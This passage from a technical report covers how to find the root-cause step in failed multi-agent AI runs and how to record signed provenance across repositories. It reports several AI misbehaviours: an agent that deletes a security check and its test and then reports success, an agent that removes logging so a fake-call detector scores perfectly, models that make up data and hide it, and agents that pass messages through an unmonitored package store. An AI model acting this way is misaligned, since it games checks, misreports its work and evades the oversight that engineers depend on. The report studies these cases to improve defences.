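The coding and command-line runs most resemble the session-handling change, because separate agents diagnose the problem, make the change and verify it. Of these runs, 80 in the sample contained explicit instructions between agents, and in 41 of those, the root step was one of the instructions. This partly reflects the labelling rule, which selects the instruction if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out. Still, the result suggests that looking only at the agent that edited the code would miss the origin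 of many failures.

The rule would be hard to apply to A, because the planner's brief left out the user's condition but didn't tell A to remove the check.

### Locating unsafe steps

All the datasets so far concern failed tasks, but a run can complete its task and still include a dangerous step. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such steps when nobody is attacking the agent. In one example, an agent rescheduling a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs that couldn't cause serious or irreversible harm.

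The dataset has 596 runs with an average length of 24 steps, and 430 of the runs are unsafe. Most are synthetic. A model generated a safe run and then changed one to three steps to add a risk, and three people checked the result. The other 60 are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents. A model being tested first has to classify a run as safe or unsafe, then list every risky step and label the type of mistake, such as exceeding the user's authority or skipping a required confirmation.

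Models were much better at detecting unsafe runs than at finding the steps where they went wrong. The benchmark uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 for detecting unsafe runs. For finding the steps, it scored 46 when it had to choose among five broad types of mistake and 36 when it had to name one of twelve subtypes. No model reached 37 when it had to name the subtype.

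The scoring is also fairly generous, since a step counts as found if the model's answer is within three steps of it. In a 24-step run, that window covers more than a quarter of the log. The labels are probably also cleaner than they would be in practice, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs that all three reviewers accepted.

A monitor with these abilities could help the company decide which runs a person should read. It would be a poor substitute for that person, especially for finding which step to correct.

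### How much the labels can support

The 24% score shouldn't be judged against a target of 100%, because people disagree about the answers. In the 294 *LongRCA Bench* runs with more than one annotator, two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time and the same role 66.1% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart.

This gives a rough idea of how well a person would score. Suppose each annotator independently finds the final answer with probability *q*, and two annotators who miss it rarely choose the same wrong step. They then agree about *q*² of the time, so *q* is about 0.63. A model that read these logs as well as one annotator would score around 63%. RCTA's 24% is still far below that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap to 100%.

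Uncertain labels matter less when comparing methods on the same runs. *LongRCA Bench* drew one of the available human labels for each of the 294 runs, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that RCTA came first every time. But small differences between methods, such as the difference of two Magentic-One logs, could easily come from a few debatable labels.

Annotator agreement also varies between datasets. Qi and colleagues' three annotators agreed more on customer-service and similar tool-use tasks (a Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, of 0.91) than on longer coding tasks (0.67). Coding runs may be harder to label. Percentages from different datasets shouldn't be compared, because the datasets differ in annotator agreement, tasks, log lengths and rules for choosing a step.

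### Whether a near miss is useful

An investigator may not need the exact step. In *LongRCA Bench*, RCTA came within five steps of the correct step in 37.4% of runs. An investigator could first check the step RCTA picked and the five on either side, which means reading 11 steps instead of 156, and would lose little time if the error wasn't there.

A guess is much more likely to land within five steps of the error in a short log. On the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, the all-at-once method came that close 43% of the time, binary search 36% and step by step 34%. Judging by the lengths of those logs, a random guess would do so about 35% of the time, if the decisive step is equally likely to be anywhere. Binary search and step by step therefore did about as well as chance by this measure, even though their scores were much higher than those for exact steps.

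Distance in the log can also be the wrong measure. The planner's briefs might be hundreds of tool calls before B's upgrade. An answer a few steps from the briefs would probably lead the investigator to all three of them and to the missing condition, while one equally close to the upgrade would keep the investigator in the service repository. A more useful measure for nested work would be whether a method finds the right handoff or subtask.

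Although the three methods in Who&When give wrong answers about some single runs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the Magentic-One logs. A company with many failed runs could use these methods to decide which agent's instructions to improve first.

Qi and colleagues tested the practical effect more directly by turning each diagnosis into advice and rerunning the task. Success improved by 10.8% on average. The method behind these diagnoses had found the exact step only 34% of the time on average across their seven sets of test runs, so imperfect diagnoses can evidently help. That accuracy may be enough for an agent that can easily try again, but not for an incident report that says which agent caused a security breach.

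### The missing data on several repositories

Very little of this evidence resembles the session-handling change. Who&When and HINTBench have no software-repository tasks. TraceElephant has 44 SWE-Agent runs. *LongRCA Bench* has 128 runs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and 42 command-line runs. Qi and colleagues labelled another 86 SWE-bench Pro runs, averaging about 120 steps, and their method found the critical step in 21.

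*LongRCA Bench* lists two other coding datasets, RootSE with 102 runs and *Failure as a Process* with 1,184, so coding failures aren't especially rare in this research. The gap is in coverage of changes that span repositories. Each SWE-bench task concerns a single repository, and a run fails when that repository's tests fail.

Locating the first error across several repositories would be harder in ways these tests don't measure. The benchmarks supply one log in a fixed order, from a run already known to have failed. The company would have transcripts from four agents, three commit histories and a deployment record, and might not know for weeks that anything was wrong. Somebody would have to collect and connect these records before applying any of the methods. METR's investigators spent much of their six days at OpenAI on this kind of reconstruction.

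Until somebody tests the methods on such cases, a sensible investigation would combine them. The engineer could use bisection or delta debugging to find the code changes that produce the fault, because a test can confirm those, and then trace the briefs and inputs back from each change, using a model to find likely places to look. If the model's output indicates that the planner may have dropped a condition, the engineer can easily check this against the user's original message, provided the company still has it.

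## Recording provenance across tasks and repositories

To investigate the laptop theft, the company has to connect records from several agents and repositories. It could avoid most of this work by saving the connections while the agents run. Provenance is the record of which tasks, inputs, agents and approvals produced an output. A good record would let an engineer trace any line of code to the decision that led to it and see what else that decision affected.

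### What each task's record has to contain

The table gives possible records for two tasks in the session-handling example. Labels such as L2 stand for hashes of exact content. K2 is the package that the library's release job built from L2.

| Field | Agent A's task | Agent B's task |
|---|---|---|
| Task and parent | T2, started by the planner's task T1 | T3, started by T1 |
| Inputs | Brief A, library L1 | Brief B, service S1, package K2 |
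| Agent and model | Program and model, with versions | The same |
| Authority | Write access to the library, from the user through the planner | Write access to the service, from the user through the planner |
| Tool calls | Changed the token's lifetime, deleted the revocation check and its test, ran the remaining tests | Changed the library's version number, ran the tests |
| Outputs | Library L2, changelog note, four-word report | Service S2, report |
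| Test evidence | Pass, on code L2 with test suite Q2 | Pass, on code S2 and package K2 with test suite V1 |
| Approval | A developer, for the diff from L1 to L2 | A developer, for the diff from S1 to S2 |

The record includes a hash of the test suite, following Gao and colleagues, whose notation for test evidence consists of a hash of the code, a hash of the tests, and the result. If the library's previous result used test suite Q1, the change to Q2 shows that A altered the tests it then passed.

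A complete list of inputs can also show what an agent didn't read. B's record doesn't include the library's changelog, so B never read the note telling callers to check for revocation. An engineer can draw this conclusion only if the recording program captures every file the agent opens.

One rule is enough to connect the records. Task *r* may have influenced task *s* if some output of *r* is also an input of *s*:

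out(*r*) ∩ in(*s*) ≠ ∅

The rule covers handoffs as well as code, because brief A is an output of the planner and an input to A. The parent identifier is still useful for tracing authority and finding subagents whose work nobody used.

### Tracing back from the fault and forward from its cause

The engineer starts with the version of the service that accepted a revoked session, and follows the matching hashes backwards:

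1. The deployment record lists service S2, which is an output of B's task.
2. B's record lists package K2. The release job's record shows that it built K2 from library L2, which is an output of A's task.
3. A's and B's records each list a brief, and both briefs are outputs of the planner's task.
4. The planner's record lists the user's request as an input.

The hashes identify the right documents but can't show what those documents leave out, so the company must also keep the text of the request and the briefs.

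The engineer can also follow the same links forward. Starting from L2, the engineer finds the package, B's upgrade, the deployment, and agent C's removal of the revocation service. C's removal is linked to L2 because C read L2 when it looked for callers. The backward search misses this removal, but the engineer needs to know about it before reverting B's upgrade, because reverting the upgrade alone would cause an outage. A's tool calls may also have had other effects, such as closing a ticket or leaving files in a shared cache.

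A forward search lists everything that *could* have been affected. If another agent read L2 while correcting a spelling mistake, its work is on the list too. The engineer can use the list to see what to check, but most of it may be harmless.

The planner needs more than one record. If a single record covered its whole job, its inputs would include A's report and its outputs would include all three briefs. A forward search from A would then pass through the report to the brief A received before starting. Saving a new record each time the planner sends or receives something avoids this.

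No existing standard produces all of this for nested agents in several repositories, but several of them cover parts of it.

### Session data attached to commits

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed format for recording which code came from an AI model. A record lists files and line ranges. For each range, it can give the conversation that produced the lines, the model, and whether the contributor was a human, an AI or a mixture. To look up a line, an engineer runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the trace for that commit.

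The coding tool captures the data as the agent works. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes one way to do this with Claude Code's hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session.

With this design, an engineer can trace B's upgrade, because the line with the new version number leads to B's conversation. A's deletion is harder to trace, because line ranges refer to the file after the change, and the deleted revocation check is no longer in it. The engineer would have to look up something else that A changed, such as the token's lifetime, and read about the deletion in the same conversation.

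The format has no field for a parent task, the repository name, or approvals. Tools can put this information in the record's free-form metadata, but other tools may not be able to interpret it. The commit is also optional, so a valid record can consist of only a version, an identifier, a time, and a statement that an AI contributed lines 1 to 50 of some file.

Links to commits can also break, because developers often squash several commits into one or rebase them onto a newer version, which changes their hashes. Cursor leaves it to tool builders to decide how to store traces and handle rebases and merges. The tool agentdiff, which is based on the format, identifies each trace by its own random number and treats the commit hash as extra information.

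Version 0.1.0 of the specification, dated January 2026, is a request for comments. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April entry in the software consultancy's review of new technology, placed the specification in the "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams.

Other tools attach more of the session. Git AI adds the agent and session to Git's line-by-line history, and Trace stores full transcripts on a separate branch of the repository. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, propose a schema that records both the code's authors and the conversation. A full transcript would contain A's brief. But if each repository stores only its own agents' transcripts, A's transcript is in the library, B's is in the service, and the planner's may not be in any of the three repositories.

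### Distributed tracing

Companies already use distributed tracing to follow a request through many programs. Each operation produces a *span*, a record with a start and end time, its own identifier, and the identifier of the operation that started it. These identifiers link the spans into a tree, which suits nested subagents.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for this kind of data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for details such as an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model, and the number of tokens used. The program that runs the agents records these details as it runs. The conventions are still in development. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August.

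For the session-handling change, a trace would show that the planner started A, B and C, and how long each one ran. It wouldn't contain the briefs by default, because recording messages and system instructions is opt-in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal or other sensitive data. The agent conventions also have no attribute for a commit or a repository, so a company would have to add its own to connect a span to L2.

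The tree can lose branches when agents run in parallel. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design document for a multi-agent framework, explains that OpenTelemetry tracks the current operation separately for each thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others). A subtask on a new thread can't use that record to find its parent. The document proposes explicitly passing each parent's key to its subtasks.

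Recording the parent isn't enough if every tool does it differently. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes this problem in the AI modules of Drupal, a system for managing websites. The modules record all the data needed to rebuild a chain of agent calls, but they store the calling agent's identifier only in a list of free-form tags, behind a special prefix.

Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes sending the identifiers of the user and the acting agent with each request. It would use W3C Baggage, a standard header for such values. Baggage isn't signed, so unlike a delegation token, it doesn't prove that the user delegated anything.

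Tracing also follows calls, but much of the influence in the example went through code. If B upgraded the library a week later in a new session, B's work would be in a different trace. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to another trace, but B's program would need the identifier of A's span.

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the company keeps a random 10%, and A, B and C work in separate sessions, it would have all three traces in only one case in a thousand (0.1³). Sampling works for measuring average speed but poorly for investigating a single incident.

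### Provenance graphs

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing where things came from. It distinguishes entities (such as a file or a brief), activities (such as an edit), and agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. Part of the session-handling change looks like this in PROV's terms:

- Brief A *was generated by* the planner's task.
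- A's task *used* brief A and library L1.
- Library L2 *was generated by* A's task.
- L2 *was derived from* L1.
- A *acted on behalf of* the planner.

Unlike the simple hash rule, PROV distinguishes using an input from deriving an output from it. If an agent reads ten files and writes one, the record can state that the new file was derived from only two of them. But someone has to establish that, which, as with secrecy labels, is rarely possible for a language model, so an agent's record can usually support only "used".

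*PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover agents' prompts, responses and decisions, so users can trace them into the rest of a workflow with a query.

PROV can describe the whole chain from the user's request to the deployment, including every approval. But it is only a vocabulary, so other software has to record the facts and use the same identifier for each item everywhere. If the library's records identify L2 by its commit and the service's records identify it by a version number, the graph splits in two where the engineer needs to follow it from one repository to the other.

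### How in-toto connects signed steps

The designs described so far don't necessarily prevent someone from changing a record later. in-toto, an open-source framework for securing how software is made, relies on signatures. A project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps, the public keys of those allowed to perform each one, and rules about the files. Whoever performs a step produces a signed record called a *link*. According to in-toto's *Metadata Model*, a link contains the command, the hashes of the files before and after the step, the command's printed output, and details of the environment.

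in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* has three steps and two workers, Bob and Carl:

1. Bob copies a repository, which creates the file foo.py.
2. Bob updates the version number in foo.py. A rule requires the files he starts with to match the output of step 1.
3. Carl packs the files into an archive. The files he starts with must match the output of step 2.

If *P*₁(*f*) is the hash of file *f* at the end of step 1, and *M*₂(*f*) is its hash at the start of step 2, the first of these rules requires

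*M*₂(*f*) = *P*₁(*f*)

for every file it covers. If somebody alters foo.py between the two steps, the hashes differ and verification fails. A further rule disallows any file that the others don't mention, so nobody can slip in an extra one. At the end, the verifier unpacks the archive and compares the foo.py inside with Bob's version from step 2.

The check is stricter about files than about commands. If Carl runs a different command from the one in the layout, verification generally gives only a warning. For important steps, the owner can require matching evidence from several people with different keys.

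### A layout for three repositories and their agents

The same matching could connect subagents and repositories. The following layout for the session-handling change is a proposal that nobody has tested.

| Step | Who signs | Inputs that must match an earlier output | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The chat service, for the user | None | The user's request |
| Plan | The program running the planner | The user's request | Briefs A, B and C |
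| Edit library | The program running A | Brief A | L2 |
| Release library | The release job | L2 | K2 |
| Upgrade service | The program running B | Brief B, K2 | S2 |
| Remove revocation service | The program running C | Brief C, L2, S2 | Deployment configuration D2 |
| Deploy | The deployment job | K2, S2, D2 | The versions in production |

The company would first have to save requests and briefs as files, because in-toto can match only things that have a hash. It would also need a record from the release job to connect the chain between A and B, because L2 and K2 have different hashes even though one contains the other's code.

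In in-toto's newer attestation format, a signed statement identifies the artifacts it describes purely by hash, so file names matter less. A record in the service repository can therefore refer to an artifact from the library repository without giving its location there.

Somebody has to own a layout that covers all three repositories. The teams can keep their own layouts, because in-toto doesn't tie a link to a particular layout. A's link could be used to verify both the library's ordinary release and the joint change.

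The hardest part is probably that a layout lists its steps in advance, while a planner decides how many subagents to start as it works. The company could define one general step that any subagent's task must satisfy. Alternatively, in-toto lets whoever performs a step supply a smaller layout for it, which would match the nesting of subagents. But then the planner would write the rules its own subagents have to follow.

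### SLSA and the link from source to package

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework of increasingly strict requirements for how a project makes its software. *SLSA*, a glossary entry last reviewed in August 2026, describes the framework's central document as a signed statement in in-toto's format. The statement records the source repository and commit, the system that ran the build, and the build's starting point and settings. The layout needs this information to connect L2 to K2.

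In November 2025, SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added a Source Track for threats that arise while people write, review and manage source code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, Level 2 of the track is about history and provenance, while Level 3 is about continuously enforcing technical controls.

A build statement begins with a commit, so it can't show which brief led to that commit. The exact provenance format is only a recommendation in SLSA, so two organisations could both follow SLSA and still produce records that can't be joined without some conversion.

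### Systems that people have built

OpenFab is an experimental open-source program that applies several of these ideas to agents. TODO Group, a community of companies' open-source offices, published an account of a demonstration it saw on 30 June 2026. OpenFab turns a request into a specification with criteria that a program can check. It then writes the code, runs the checks and, if they pass, signs a statement of how it produced the result. A set number of people must approve the change, and their approvals become part of the record. The statements stay with the repository if it moves to another host.

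For the session-handling change, the specification would be the most useful part if it included a criterion for revoked sessions. But OpenFab also generates the specification, so it could omit that condition, as the planner did. It would then sign an accurate record that the change met an incomplete specification. The account of the demonstration includes no test results.

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, goes further by using provenance to decide what one agent may tell another. The agents analyse data from a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays. An agent can finish a task only by submitting a report, and a program called the validator rejects the report unless each number in it satisfies one of three conditions:

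- it appears in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool;
- it appears in the user's request;
- the report gives its location in a published paper.

Numbers from shell output, web pages, failed runs or synthetic data don't count. The validator also compares each cited output with its recorded hash. Each output lists the earlier outputs it came from. The validator doesn't check whether the cited paper contains the number, because text extracted from PDFs is too unreliable.

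Since the agents also write analysis tools, Zhou tested how well the pipeline keeps faulty ones out. He planted 65 defects in the toolkit. The automatic checks stopped 18, and a reviewing model from a different company stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. A software team might not tolerate that many false rejections, even though an agent can revise and resubmit. These figures measure the checks on new tools, not how often the validator stops a false number.

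The pipeline also repeated a published analysis of the black hole Cygnus X-1, using about $55 of model calls. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values within three standard errors, but the 10 that measured the degree of polarisation, or how it changes with energy, were all too low. The pipeline detected this pattern but not its cause, which a companion paper traced to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections. The validator had linked every number to its source, but an engineer would still have needed to examine the method.

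A validator like this would not have caught A's report, "Lifetime extended, tests pass." The report was true, and A could have cited a test run to support it. The validator can reject a claim without a source, but it can't detect when a report leaves out something it should have included.

### Detecting changes to a log

An engineer who relies on a log needs to know that nobody has edited it. The usual method is a hash chain. If *e*ᵢ is the log's *i*th entry, the logger computes

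*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

and signs the latest value. Changing any entry changes every later hash. Somebody could still cut off the end of the log and present an older signature, so the company should keep a copy of the latest value elsewhere.

In *TrajMark*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) study logs published without signatures or a hash chain. Their program hides evidence in the agent's actions by adding extra read-only actions, called seals, as the agent works. The form of each seal depends on a secret key and on the edits and tests that came before it. Someone with the key can later recompute the seals and see where they stop matching.

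Zeng and colleagues tested this with three coding agents and three models. When the researchers changed one action at a time, the program detected between 95.5% and 100% of the changes, depending on the agent and model. In a separate test with random changes, it traced 95.8% of them to a stretch of the log, though not to the exact action. The agents solved 26.9% of their tasks with the seals and 26.3% without, so the extra actions apparently did little harm.

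Despite these numbers, the seals protect only the type, order and target file of important actions, not full commands or the contents of outputs. Someone could change "test failed" to "test passed" in an output without breaking any seal. Anyone with the key can also produce valid seals for a false log, and an alarm may come from a technical failure instead of tampering. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that signed logs are better wherever a trusted logger exists. A company that runs its own agents can usually provide one, so TrajMark seems most useful for logs that pass through someone else's system.

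### A valid record of an unsafe change

A harmful change can have flawless provenance. In the session-handling example, every hash would match and every signature would be valid. Brief A would be exactly what the planner wrote, and L2 would be the library that A produced. Signatures can also be valid after a break-in, because an attacker who controls a build system can use it to sign a malicious release.

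Following a layout also proves little unless its steps are good ones. The three steps in in-toto's example don't include a test or a review, so software that satisfies that layout could be untested. A correct link to a source doesn't guarantee a correct claim either. Zhou cites an evaluation of Kosmos, a research system that links each statement in its reports to a paper or a piece of analysis. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of 102 such statements accurate.

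Supporters of provenance can reply that it was never meant to replace testing. In the example, an engineer could use it to trace the fault to the briefs in minutes and find every other change built on the same mistake. A merge gate can also use the record before anything goes wrong, for instance by requiring a second reviewer whenever the test-suite hash changes. That would have brought A's deleted test to somebody's attention.

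Few projects seem to have written such rules. Gao, Li and colleagues examined 50 GitHub repositories for *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) and found none with a project-wide system that set out what evidence an AI-assisted change needs and who must verify it. They then gave 15 people changes to review, some with material organised around explicit project rules. The reviewers identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with that material and 15 of 37 without it. This small test checked whether people can find the right information, and it doesn't show that they accept fewer faulty changes with the material.

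### Reasons, keys and private data

Some formats also save an agent's reasoning, and Birkholz and Heldt's draft has a separate type of entry for it. This reasoning doesn't reliably show which decision led to a given line, because a model's explanation is also generated text and may not match what determined the choice.

Agents don't always describe their actions accurately. In a test by Yang and colleagues that Zhou reports, seven models had to analyse empty or insufficient data and weren't allowed to report a failure. They made up data in 57.1% of runs and didn't disclose it in 20.6% of all runs. When they could report a failure, they still made up data in 55.6% of runs, but the share of runs with undisclosed made-up data fell to 3.2%.

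A company should therefore treat an agent's stated reasons as leads to check. If agent C says it removed the revocation service because nothing called it, an engineer can look in C's tool calls for a search for callers and see what it returned. But if agent A says it deleted the check to simplify the code, no tool call can confirm that this was its reason.

An agent that can read the signing key can sign a test run that never happened, so Assay keeps its key away from the agent. Letting an agent control the logging program is just as dangerous. Zhou describes an experiment in which an agent was revising its own code to make its model fake fewer tool calls. The code logged a marker at each real call, the model copied the marker into its fake calls, and a script counted the copies to detect the fakes. The agent removed the logging, so the script found no copies and gave a perfect score, even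 though the model was still faking calls.

The logger and its signing key should be kept outside the agent's reach. In Zhou's pipeline, the operating system similarly blocks the agents from the repository that contains the checks. The logger should also record tool calls directly, because an agent's own account of its work may be false even if the logger's signature on it is genuine. Even a well-protected logger misses anything sent through an unmonitored channel, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

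Finally, complete records are large and full of private information, mostly because of the content they hold rather than the hashes. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a hundred of them need only about 3 KB. The company could keep the hashes for years and store the content separately, with limited access and a deletion date. Once the content is deleted, a hash can still confirm that somebody else's copy is genuine, but it can't bring back the text. Hashes of short texts can also leak information, because anyone can hash a list of customers' names and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash, as HMAC does, stops anyone without the key from doing this.

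If the company can't keep everything, it makes sense to delete tool output first, since that is usually the largest part. The user's request and the three briefs take up a few kilobytes, and nobody can find the missing condition without them.
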